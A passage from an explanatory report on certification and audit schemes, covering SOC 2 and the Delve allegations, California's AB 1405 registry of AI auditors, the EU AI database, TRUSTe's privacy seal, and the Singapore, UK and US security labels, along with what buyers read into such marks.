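Outsiders who could see the certificates found these faults, not the auditors the issuers paid, though the annual audits did keep issuers to a basic routine. The browser makers are not perfectly neutral either, since Google also issues certificates and competes with the companies it judges. Public logs and incident reports limit this danger because anyone can check whether the evidence supports Google's judgments.

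### SOC 2 reports and the Delve allegations

SOC 2 reports, in which accountants assess a service company's controls, have no general public registry. A supplier usually sends its report to customers in confidence. A buyer can look up the accounting firm's licence, but generally cannot find out how many reports the firm signs, how often it finds serious exceptions, or whether a client has recently left a stricter firm.

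The accounting profession relies mainly on inspection by other accountants. Firms enrolled in the national programme must be inspected every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025). Some accountants worry that firms can still mass-produce reports. Software companies sell tools that collect a client's evidence, and many refer clients to a network of auditors. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* warns that a few small firms in such a network could sign large numbers of reports. Terry O'Brien of Schellman, which competes with those firms, told the journal that some of their reports are identical apart from the client's logo. The AICPA has since told its reviewers how to look for weak SOC 2 work, and one of its vice-presidents said in Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* that some firms rely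 too heavily on these tools.

In March 2026 an anonymous author accused one of the software companies, Delve, of fraud. Delve, which investors had valued at $300 million, promised to use AI to get clients through compliance in days. The accuser, reportedly a former client, alleged that Delve had invented evidence of tests and board meetings, and that its auditors approved reports without proper checks. Sherry reports in *The Delve Scandal*, an article in the business magazine Inc., that the accusations drew on hundreds of client reports allegedly leaked through a public spreadsheet, and that the accuser found the same wording in all of them. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) adds an allegation that some conclusions existed before the period under examination ended.

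Delve denies the allegations. It replied that templates are normal in the industry and only a starting point, that clients may choose their own auditor, and that independent auditors, not Delve, issue the final opinions. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that Delve's founders later called the accusations a "coordinated smear campaign" and that the start-up investor Y Combinator had removed Delve from its directory. Sherry notes speculation that the author had links to a competitor. One client, Wispr Flow, said its own review had found gaps between its policies and practice, but such gaps can exist without fraud.

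Buyers had no quick way to check whether the accusation against Delve was true. If, for example, a registry had shown that an audit firm with five examiners signed 500 reports in a year, a buyer could have worked out that each examiner had about two and a half working days per report and asked how that was possible. The registry would need to publish only the auditor, client, scope, dates and type of opinion, not the confidential reports.

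### California's registry of AI auditors

California's AB 1405 creates a registry of auditors but not of their audits. The state's Government Operations Agency must open it by 1 January 2029, and from that date nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit examines the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. A voluntary audit for a private mark such as AIUC-1 would fall outside the law unless it also examined those controls.

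According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the registry will show each auditor's registration number, contact details, accreditations, the state laws it audits against, and its working procedure with trade secrets removed. It must also carry a prominent notice that registration is not a state endorsement. The auditor gives its report to the audited company, and AB 1405 does not require either to publish it. The report must describe any gaps in the evidence and access the auditor received, which would help buyers if the company shared it.

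Anyone can report misconduct by an auditor through the agency's website. The agency keeps each complaint for as long as the auditor stays registered and for ten years afterward, and can share it with other state agencies. Auditors may not punish employees who complain. Any violation of the law is grounds for removal from the registry and referral to the attorney general. Before removing an auditor, the agency must explain its reasons in writing and give the auditor a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

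The bill treats accounting firms separately. If the agency decides that one has broken the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) records that, while legislators were considering the bill, the board warned about overlapping responsibilities.

Legislators also weakened the limits on moving between auditors and developers:

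| | 2025 draft | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| After the audit | No job with the audited company for 12 months | No waiting period |
| During the audit | No separate rule on job offers | The individuals doing the audit may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the company |
| Before the audit | No audit if the company had employed the auditor in the past 12 months | The ban covers only individuals who had a material role in the matter under audit |

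Under the enacted law, an auditor could finish a favourable report on Friday and start negotiating for a job with the developer on Monday. The draft described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) would have made that auditor wait a year to take the job. The weaker rule makes it easier to recruit from a small pool of experts, but the prospect of a well-paid job can influence an auditor as much as a fee can. The enacted law is stricter than the draft in one respect, because it forbids auditors to evaluate their own earlier work. Accounting firms are exempt from these limits if they follow their profession's rules.

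Small specialists may find the registry expensive. The agency estimated in 2025 that running an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, and it may set annual fees high enough to recover its reasonable costs. If 50 auditors split that cost equally, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year, while 500 would each pay $10,000 to $20,000.

The registry's biggest omission is auditors' history, since AB 1405 does not require the agency to publish complaints, violations that auditors have corrected, or removals. A buyer who cannot find a firm on the list won't know whether it lost its registration or never applied. The agency can adopt further regulations, so it could still add a public record of removals before 2029.

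### The EU database

The EU's database for high-risk AI will list systems, which will make it more useful to a buyer choosing a product. Providers do not have to register systems in it until the postponed rules for listed uses start on 2 December 2027.

Under the AI Act, an entry will name the provider and the system, describe the system's purpose and state whether it is on the market, withdrawn from sale or recalled. It will include a copy of the provider's declaration. If a notified body has certified the system, the entry will give that body's name and the certificate's number and expiry date, so readers can tell whether an outsider checked the system. The Act does not require a list of past suspensions.

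The public will not see every system. Entries for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a restricted section, and critical infrastructure systems go into national registers. General-purpose models are not entered in the database.

The Act deals with hidden rejections more directly by requiring notified bodies to tell one another when they refuse, suspend or withdraw a certificate. A provider that fails with one body should therefore not be able to start afresh with another. This stops much of the shopping around for a certificate without publicly naming every failed applicant, but buyers have to trust the notified bodies to use the information.

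### Why the certifier hesitates

A certifier that revokes a certificate loses the client's future fees, just as it would have by refusing the certificate at the outset. It also risks a lawsuit from the client and may have to explain why it issued the certificate. Suppose it would lose $30,000 in fees and faces a 5% chance of a lawsuit costing $2 million, so that revocation costs it $130,000 on average. If there is a 1% chance that anyone will discover the fault, keeping quiet is cheaper unless exposure would cost the certifier more than $13 million. At the outset, that threshold was only $3 million, because the client had no certificate to sue over.

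When a client breaks the rules, the easiest course for a certifier is to let the certificate run out rather than withdraw it. A registry can make this harder by listing "expired" and "withdrawn" as different outcomes, and by publishing how many certificates each certifier suspends and withdraws. If 5% of holders seriously broke the rules each year, a vigilant certifier with 200 clients would expect to find about ten cases a year. The chance of finding none would be below one in 10,000, so an accreditor that saw no suspensions or withdrawals year after year would have good reason to inspect the certifier.

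### Who should decide, and how quickly

Several other bodies could make the decision instead:

| Who decides | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Certifier | Already has the evidence | Loses fees and may have to admit a mistake |
| Standard owner | Has the whole mark to protect | May lose royalties |
| Accreditor | Can compare many certifiers | Can discipline the certifier more easily than the developer |
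| Public regulator | Has legal powers and does not need the developer's fees | Needs money and expertise, and may be slow |
| Large buyer or platform | Can act in days and block a product automatically | May compete with the developer or depend on it |

For AI agents, the nearest equivalent of a browser maker is probably a cloud marketplace or a large company's purchasing system. Either could check the registry automatically and refuse an agent whose certificate was no longer valid. But the biggest cloud companies sell their own AI, and frontier developers also sell directly to customers, bypassing marketplaces. A regulator would therefore be a better choice for the most dangerous models, with marketplaces enforcing its decisions where they can.

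Whoever decides needs a procedure that is fair to the developer and does not punish its customers for choosing a certified product. One version, which borrows from the Entrust case and California's notice rule, has four steps:

1. The decision-maker tells the developer in writing what is wrong, shows it the evidence and sets a deadline for repair.
2. If the developer misses the deadline, the registry marks the certificate as suspended. The developer may not use the mark to win new customers or extend it to new versions.
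3. Existing customers get a fixed date by which to switch, after which the certificate ends for everyone.
4. The developer can appeal to people who took no part in the decision, but the suspension stays in force in the meantime.

Even if developers have a right to correct a fault, the fault should stay on the record. Otherwise a developer could break the rules until someone complained, then correct the fault and keep a clean record.

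How long customers should have to switch depends on how much harm the product could do in the meantime. Suppose an immediate withdrawal would cost them $40 million in disruption, and a 12-week transition would reduce this to $4 million. The transition would save $36 million, or $3 million a week, so it is worth allowing if the expected harm from the fault is below $3 million a week. A missing document would easily meet that test, but an agent that was leaking medical records might not. For such cases, the decision-maker needs the power to suspend a certificate at once and hear the developer's objections within days. AB 1405 doesn't explicitly give California's agency that power over auditors, since the agency must let them fix or contest a problem before it removes them.

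Unlike Symantec's customers, an AI developer can often switch everyone back to a previous version that is still certified, if the fault arrived with a new version of the model. Customers would lose some recent improvements but keep a working product, so the regulator could suspend the new version much sooner. This works only if the registry certifies each version separately and the developer keeps the old one ready to run.

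## Do marks inform buyers, and which firms seek them?

Most shoppers will look only at the mark, however much detail a registry contains. The mark helps them only if better firms are more likely than worse ones to have it, and if shoppers understand what it covers.

Adverse selection can make worse firms more likely to hold a certification mark. It occurs when sellers know their own quality but buyers don't, and an offer open to all sellers appeals most to the bad ones. Suppose a privacy seal costs a website $5,000 a year and the company selling it barely checks applicants. A well-known shop that customers already trust might gain $2,000 from displaying the seal, while a site that secretly sells its users' email addresses might gain $20,000. Only the dishonest site would buy the seal, so visitors would do better to ignore it than to treat it as a good sign.

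### TRUSTe's privacy seal

TRUSTe sold websites a privacy seal for up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on what applicants told it about themselves. In *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, Edelman (2009) checked roughly half a million of the most popular websites for TRUSTe membership.

Edelman judged the sites with data from SiteAdvisor, a company on whose advisory board he sat. Its software entered a new email address in each form on a site and counted the messages that arrived. On isolated virtual computers, it installed the programs that sites offered and scanned them for spyware. It also looked for scams and links to other bad sites. Edelman made the same comparison for the privacy seal of BBBOnLine, which belonged to the Better Business Bureau, a network of American business associations.

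| Group of sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

About 0.17% of trustworthy sites held TRUSTe's seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones. By the Bayes formula from the opening section, seeing the seal should have made a visitor less confident in the site. The difference remained statistically significant when Edelman controlled for each site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which can fail more of SiteAdvisor's tests.

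TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy, while TRUSTe would err in the other direction. The objection has some merit, because TRUSTe's rules did not limit how many emails a member could send or forbid it to distribute advertising software. A site could therefore fail SiteAdvisor's tests while obeying all of TRUSTe's rules. But Edelman thought users took the seal as a sign of good business practice in general. If he was right, the seal misled them even when TRUSTe had applied its rules correctly.

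TRUSTe's membership also seems to have worsened over time. Edelman checked old membership lists and found that 1.8% of the sites on the January 2000 list were untrustworthy by current standards, compared with 3.4% on the January 2006 list. These lists included more members than the main comparison, which probably explains why the 2006 figure is below 5.4%. He suggests that the first members were reputable companies whose presence made users trust the seal, and that worse sites could benefit from that trust until users noticed the change. TRUSTe did little to stop them. It had revoked only two certifications in ten years, and it concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required any member to change anything.

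BBBOnLine charged almost as much, up to $7,000 a year, but it examined applicants in more detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and have a satisfactory complaint record. The contrast suggests that checks, rather than fees, kept bad sites out, but the evidence that BBBOnLine's members were better than average is weak. At the average rate, about seven of its 287 members would have been untrustworthy, and chance would produce three or fewer about 7% of the time. Among sites with forms or downloads, Edelman's estimate for the BBBOnLine seal was negative, though not statistically significant.

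BBBOnLine's stricter privacy seal did not last. BBBOnLine had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applications, and eventually closed the programme to newcomers. A certifier that checks firms properly can lose out to one that doesn't if customers reward both seals equally.

### Skipped reviews, and a new seal for AI

TRUSTe told the public that it recertified every member each year. In 2014 the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe let clients keep describing it as a non-profit in their privacy policies after it became a for-profit company in 2008.

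TRUSTe settled for $200,000, which is less than $200 for each skipped review. The FTC (2015) approved the final order the following March. The order forbids TRUSTe from misrepresenting how it certifies companies, and each violation could cost up to $16,000, so TRUSTe faced much larger potential penalties after the case.

The company, now called TrustArc, sells a certification for responsible AI that still carries a TRUSTe seal. According to TrustArc's *Responsible AI Certification*, the company's staff guide the client through an assessment, list the gaps, suggest remedies and offer templates before awarding the seal. TrustArc presents the result as an independent review. Accredited certifiers of management systems are not allowed to give such advice, but the owner of a private seal can set its own rules.

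TrustArc again promises an annual review. The FTC's case is old and concerned privacy seals, so it is poor evidence of how carefully TrustArc examines AI companies today, but it is still a good reason for a buyer to ask when the last review took place.

### Singapore's four levels

Singapore's Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme, launched in October 2020, gives internet-connected household devices one to four stars. It uses the same scale for products whose makers declare compliance and products that are tested. The table combines the rules in the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT* (2025), the fees in its *CLS(IoT) Updates* (2025), and the applications reported in Tan's *Cybersecurity Certification/Labelling Schemes* (2023).

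| Level | What the maker must achieve | What the laboratory does | Fee since April 2025 | Share of applications, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No universal default password, a way to report security flaws, and software updates | Reviews the maker's declaration and evidence | S$57 | 82% |
| 2 | All mandatory requirements of a European standard for connected devices | Reviews the maker's declaration and evidence | S$142 | 8% |
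| 3 | Level 2, plus eight practices for secure design and maintenance | Also scans the software for known flaws and malware | S$633 | 2% |
| 4 | Level 3, plus resistance to common attacks | Also tries to break into the device | S$2,347 | 8% |

A maker works through the levels in order and can stop at any of them. The Cyber Security Agency reviews the file and awards the label. Before April 2025, makers could apply for the two lower levels without a laboratory. A laboratory must now review their documents, but it still doesn't test the device. The agency cut the Level 2 fee from S$418 at the same time, although a maker that has to pay a laboratory may not save money overall.

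The large share of applications at Level 1 is weak evidence of how makers choose, because Singapore requires that level for home routers, and routers made up 49% of labelled devices in 2023. Buyers also learn nothing from one star on a router, since every router legally on sale has at least one. The government will raise the minimum for routers to Level 2 by the end of 2027. MDDI's *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers* (2026), a factsheet from Singapore's digital ministry, explains that Level 1 does not protect against more sophisticated attacks, such as those on weak encryption.

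Makers may already be adapting. The number of labelled products rose from close to 300 in May 2023 to 870 in mid-February 2026. In November 2026, nine of the ten newest entries in the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CLS Full Product List* were routers or home Wi-Fi systems. Six of the ten were at Level 2, two at Level 4 and only two at Level 1. The list gives each product's level, status and dates, but it contains mistakes. For example, one router's label is marked "active" with an expiry date one day before its issue date.

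When countries agree to recognize each other's labels, officials must decide which level of their own scheme a foreign label matches. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CLS(IoT) for Manufacturers* equates Germany's label with Level 2 and compliance with Britain's product security law with Level 1. A Korean certificate at the Basic level, which requires laboratory testing, counts as Level 3. A manufacturer can't use a Singapore label obtained this way to get a label from a third country, so products approved under one lenient scheme can't use that approval to get labels from all the others.

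Japan joined on 1 June 2026. *Regarding Mutual Recognition Application for Singapore CLS & JC-STAR*, from IPA, the Japanese agency that handles the applications, treats a Singapore label as meeting only part of the criteria for Japan's lowest level. The maker can skip the matching items on the checklist but has to complete the others. Recognition can also lose its value when a partner drops its label. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Singapore Signs Memorandum of Cooperation with Japan on Mutual Recognition* (2026) notes that Finland, the first country to sign such an agreement with Singapore, ended its own label on 31 July 2025.

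### Cyber Essentials and the careful applicant

Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme offers two levels of certificate, which both last a year and cover the same five controls: firewalls, secure settings, user access, protection from malware, and security updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation answers a questionnaire, a board member signs it off, and a certification body reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's computers and networks. Since only the method of checking differs, comparing the two levels should be a good way to learn what an audit adds.

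DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) cites 2022 insurance data in which organisations with a certificate made 80% fewer claims than others with the same policy. When the evaluation came out, the UK government cited a newer figure showing that certified organisations were 92% less likely to claim, and concluded that the scheme was working.

Careful firms may simply be more likely to apply for certification. In an invented example where certification has no effect, careful firms have a 1% chance of making a claim each year and careless firms have an 11% chance. If 95% of certified firms are careful but only 35% of the others are, 1.5% of certified firms will claim each year, compared with 7.5% of the others. Certified firms would then be 80% less likely to claim, even though certification changed nobody's behaviour. DSIT accepts that certified organisations "may be more predisposed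 to being cyber secure". Most of those surveyed thought it highly likely that they would have put the controls in place anyway.

Whether certification makes firms careful or attracts firms that already are matters less to a buyer than to a government. A buyer who wants a safe supplier benefits from the certificate either way. TRUSTe's seal, by contrast, attracted less careful firms. A government considering compulsory certification needs to know whether it would make careless firms safer, and the insurance figures can't show that.

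Better evidence on mandatory certification comes from the wealth manager St. James's Place, which required Cyber Essentials Plus across its partner network. The NCSC, the government's cyber security centre, reports around 80% fewer security incidents afterwards. Because partners had no choice, self-selection can't explain much of that fall. Other security improvements may have contributed, though, since there was no similar network without the requirement to compare against. Separately, DSIT cites a 2015 study in which the scheme's controls dealt with 99% of the vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet.

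DSIT's evaluation did not compare the number of breaches at certified and uncertified organisations, because successful attacks can be rare and victims may hide them. It relied mostly on surveys of 606 current or former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. The insurance figures do not separate the two certification levels, so it is unclear whether paying for the audit reduces claims further.

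Of 53 organisations certified to ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, but not to Cyber Essentials, 42% met only some of the five basic controls in Cyber Essentials. An AI developer certified to ISO/IEC 42001 could likewise lack a basic safeguard.

### The US Cyber Trust Mark

The United States requires devices to be tested before they can carry its Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary label for wireless household devices. The White House announced the mark in July 2023, and the Federal Communications Commission adopted the rules in March 2024. An accredited laboratory, which can belong to the manufacturer, tests the device, and a separate label administrator decides whether it may carry the mark. Buyers can use a code beside the mark to find details such as how long the manufacturer will supply security updates.

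The government launched the mark in January 2025, with the testing company UL Solutions as lead administrator. Later that year the Commission began to investigate UL Solutions over its ties to China, and the company withdrew in December 2025, before shoppers could find the mark on products. An executive order in June 2025 had directed federal agencies to require the mark, from 4 January 2027, on the connected consumer devices they buy. That requirement gives manufacturers a reason to seek the mark, but they cannot get it unless someone administers the scheme.

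### What people read into a label

Shoppers respond to security labels. In Australia, the government's behavioural economics team, BETA (2025), had almost 6,000 people choose smart devices in a simulated online shop where some devices carried a label. One label design stated in plain text the date until which the maker guaranteed security updates, another gave the date with an icon, and a third showed a security rating. The plain-text date made people more likely to choose a device.

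Survey evidence is less certain, because people may say they care about security and then buy the cheapest camera. Tan reports that 82% of Singaporeans surveyed took the cybersecurity label into account when buying smart devices. In a survey covered by OpenGov Asia, only half of adults had heard of the label.

Scharowski and colleagues (2023) found a similar effect on trust in an early study of AI labels, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, for which they interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302. They asked survey respondents how much they trusted AI, and whether they would use it, in low- and high-stakes situations. A certification label increased both trust and willingness to use the AI, particularly when the stakes were high. In the interviews, a label could ease worries about privacy more readily than worries about how well the system performed.

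These results are only partly encouraging. A label that makes people trust an AI system more is useful only if the system deserves that trust, and is otherwise harmful. Neither experiment varied whether the label was true or had participants choose between a self-declared label and an audited one. The Australian designs gave a government web address without stating who had checked the device, so a shopper could easily have assumed that the government had.

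In interviews for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of AI labels, participants disagreed on how much the method of certification matters. One wanted a central body so that "not everyone is allowed to make up their own label", while another cared mainly that the result was correct. Some also worried that technical measurements on a label would overwhelm or bore ordinary users.

Business buyers seem to notice the difference between the basic and Plus certificates. In DSIT's survey, 48% of Cyber Essentials users saved time checking a potential supplier that held the basic certificate, and 59% did when the supplier held Plus. But these users had been through the scheme themselves, so they were more likely to know what the two levels involve. Among organisations that had never held a certificate, only 25% had greater confidence in certified suppliers, compared with 75% of users.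 A household choosing an AI tutor is more like the organisations that had never held a certificate.

### What a label should say about its route

A rating given as a number or a row of stars doesn't show how a product was checked. In Singapore's scheme, the laboratory only reads the maker's documents for ratings up to two stars and examines the software from three stars up, but the label shows this change as just one more star. The Cloud Security Alliance uses the same label, "Level 2", for two different kinds of check.

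A label could state the certification route in a few words. "Maker's own statement, documents reviewed, product not tested" would fit Singapore's Level 2. The label for an AI agent that had passed an audit might say "Tested by", followed by the auditor's name, the version and the month. The Australian experiment suggests that shoppers can use one plain fact of this sort. Details such as which tests the auditor ran can go in the registry, where business buyers will look for them.

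Honest firms that declare their own compliance may complain that "not tested" makes them look bad. They would lose some sales, but the wording would also stop them from benefiting from the reputation of firms that paid for a test. Before settling on the wording, a standard owner should show the same product to several groups of shoppers, with a different label for each group, and ask who checked it. If many people answer "the government" when the maker only signed a form, the owner should change the wording.

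Clear wording won't help buyers compare marks that have different purposes. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's panel warned that buyers won't be able to compare AI certifications until governments settle what certification is for. A label should therefore also name the property checked, such as resistance to manipulation or protection of personal data, and avoid claiming that a product is "trustworthy" or "responsible" in general.

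### Fees and missing small firms

A flat fee costs firms with few sales more per device. Singapore's Level 4 fee is about S$4.70 per device for a maker that sells 500 and less than five cents for one that sells 50,000, excluding laboratory charges. The small maker may stop at Level 1 even if its device would pass every test, and shoppers who see one star will then think the device is less secure.

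Figures for Cyber Essentials show the same tilt towards large firms. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), by a British security company, divides the certificates issued in the year to June 2026 by the number of businesses with employees:

| Employees | Certificates per 100 businesses | Share of certificates that went on to the audited level |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 1.4 | 28% |
| 10 to 49 | 7.4 | 30% |
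| 50 to 249 | 23.8 | 40% |
| 250 or more | 51.6 | 50% |

These figures are estimates of uptake because one company can hold several certificates. Price can explain only some of the gap at the basic level, where certification starts at £320 plus VAT, according to the security consultancy Pyralink. A firm with ten employees could usually afford that, but it may have nobody to do the work and no customer asking for the certificate. Customers, regulators, insurers and other outsiders required about 29% of the certificates, and large companies are more likely to bid for contracts that require one.

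A buyer who accepted only certified suppliers would exclude almost 99% of Britain's smallest employers, many of which are careful. A small firm's lack of a mark is therefore weak evidence of bad practice, and a buyer can learn more by asking a few direct questions. The same will be true of AI start-ups if only large developers can afford audits.

Scheme owners can make certification favour larger firms less without making the assessment less strict. Singapore waived its application fees for the first year, and Cyber Essentials includes free cyber insurance for organisations with a turnover below £20 million. Fees that rise with turnover would also help. Lower fees might attract careless firms, but TRUSTe's high fees did not keep such firms away, so the scheme would have to rely on its assessors to reject them.
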